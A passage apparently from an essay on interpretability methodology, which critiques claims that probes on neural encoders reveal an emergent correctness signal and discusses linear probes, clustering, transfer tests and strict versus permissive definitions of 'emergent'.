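The second prediction concerned web server logs, where the probe had to decode the number of large responses so far in a session. The gap was 0.29, and still 0.22 after controlling for position in the session. These are toy models, and the experimenter may have misjudged what the training task requires, since a running count could help the model predict what comes next. But the failed predictions weaken an inference that Nellessen also relies on, from what would help with the training task to what the representation contains. They also show the value of fixing predictions in advance, since it would have been easy to explain after the maze result why a model should remember where it started.

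### What the probe's labels contribute

Even if the encoder was not trained on correctness labels, the probe was, and a flexible enough probe can compute correctness itself from other information in the hidden state. In the Canberra example, a probe that can multiply a and b will label every item correctly, even if the hidden state records only which question and which answer the item contains. The probe has then learned the relation between question and answer from the labels, and the encoder has only supplied the inputs in a readable form. This is a reason to use linear probes for claims about emergence, although Pimentel and colleagues would use the most accurate probe available.

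A linear probe can also create a misleading signal, because it can fit any direction that predicts the labels. If the labels correlate with writing style, the probe can learn a direction for style, which the experimenter then mistakes for correctness.

Clustering avoids this by grouping the hidden states without labels and then checking whether the groups match correctness. Success would show that the division is prominent enough in the representation to be found without labels, but not that it is about correctness. In Nellessen's plots, which were also made without using the labels, valid and invalid texts separated clearly only where their vocabulary probably differed.

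A clustering algorithm's failure to separate right answers from wrong ones is even less informative. Suppose right and wrong answers differ by one standard deviation along one direction, while answers from two writers differ by four along another. A trained probe could be 69% accurate. A clustering algorithm set to find two groups would divide the answers by writer, and if both writers were right equally often, its groups would match correctness only half the time.

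Transfer to a new domain still requires labels to train the probe, but none from the test domain. It removes cues specific to one dataset, such as the habits of one answer writer, but not cues that both domains share. The most informative test domain is one where the suspected cue predicts the opposite label. In the invented dataset, short answers are usually right, and length has an AUROC of 0.85. If the test set exactly reversed this pattern, a probe that relied on length would score 0.15, while one that detected correctness would be unaffected.

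Carmichael's transfer results show how easily such evidence can look stronger than it is. A probe trained on Wikipedia text and applied to question answering, with a flag rate of 20%, caught about one in eight of the confident errors that confidence monitoring had missed. If the probe flagged a fifth of all answers, random flagging would have caught more of these errors, about one in five. The one-in-eight figure may instead be a share of all errors, but random flagging would still roughly match it if confidence monitoring alone caught 40% of them.

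In another test, a probe for Qwen 2.5 7B trained on general web text scored −0.029. Carmichael takes this failure as evidence that the label isn't trivial to predict, but we'd also expect it if the signal were specific to Wikipedia text.

### Strict and permissive uses of "emergent"

Suppose an encoder passes the control for the third claim. It was trained without correctness labels, and a probe does better on it than on the same network with random weights. But a model of common word pairs would do equally well. Whether this is an emergent correctness signal depends on how strictly we define the term.

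On a strict view, an emergent correctness signal must be a relation that no surface cue carries. A probe on sums would qualify if it distinguished true results from false ones that were off by 1, in a dataset where every result appeared equally often as true and as false. The practical argument for this view is that surface cues stop working when the data change, and someone who hears that a model has an emergent correctness signal will expect it to work on new data. Hewitt and Liang use "emergent" in roughly this way, for whatever a probe must be relying on when word identity can't explain its accuracy.

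On a permissive view, the learned regularity itself counts as emergent. The encoder's vectors came to reflect which word orders are common without anyone specifying them. Hewitt and colleagues are closer to this use of the term when they describe emergent structure as a surprisingly simple relationship between a representation and a complex property, which doesn't require that the text lack cues. Someone who holds this view can also object that the strict standard gives no clear limit on what counts as a surface cue. Length clearly is one, and word pairs probably are, but it's unclear whether a rough estimate of a sum is.

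The data-processing inequality strengthens this objection. The full text contains all the information in the hidden state, so a sufficiently powerful text baseline will always reduce the gain to zero. For any signal to qualify, the strict view therefore needs a fixed list of cues and a fixed family of classifiers, chosen before the experiment. Residualizing against length applies this standard only to the linear effects of one cue.

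The permissive view has the opposite problem, because almost anything can qualify. Heap and colleagues note that even a random network could be said to perform a simple computation, such as preserving the structure of its input. The untrained-encoder control keeps researchers who take the permissive view from counting such a computation as a discovery.

The two views disagree more about "correctness" than about "emergent". Whether a signal emerged depends on the encoder's training, which the last two controls in the table test regardless of what the signal represents. Testing whether it represents correctness requires cases where the regularity predicts the wrong answer. For example, "Humans use only ten percent of their brains" is a fluent, common and false sentence. A probe that detects familiar text should score it above most true statements about obscure subjects, while a probe that detects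 correctness should score it below them. If SONAR's encoder beat its untrained version but a probe on it failed tests like this, the signal that emerged would be one of familiarity.
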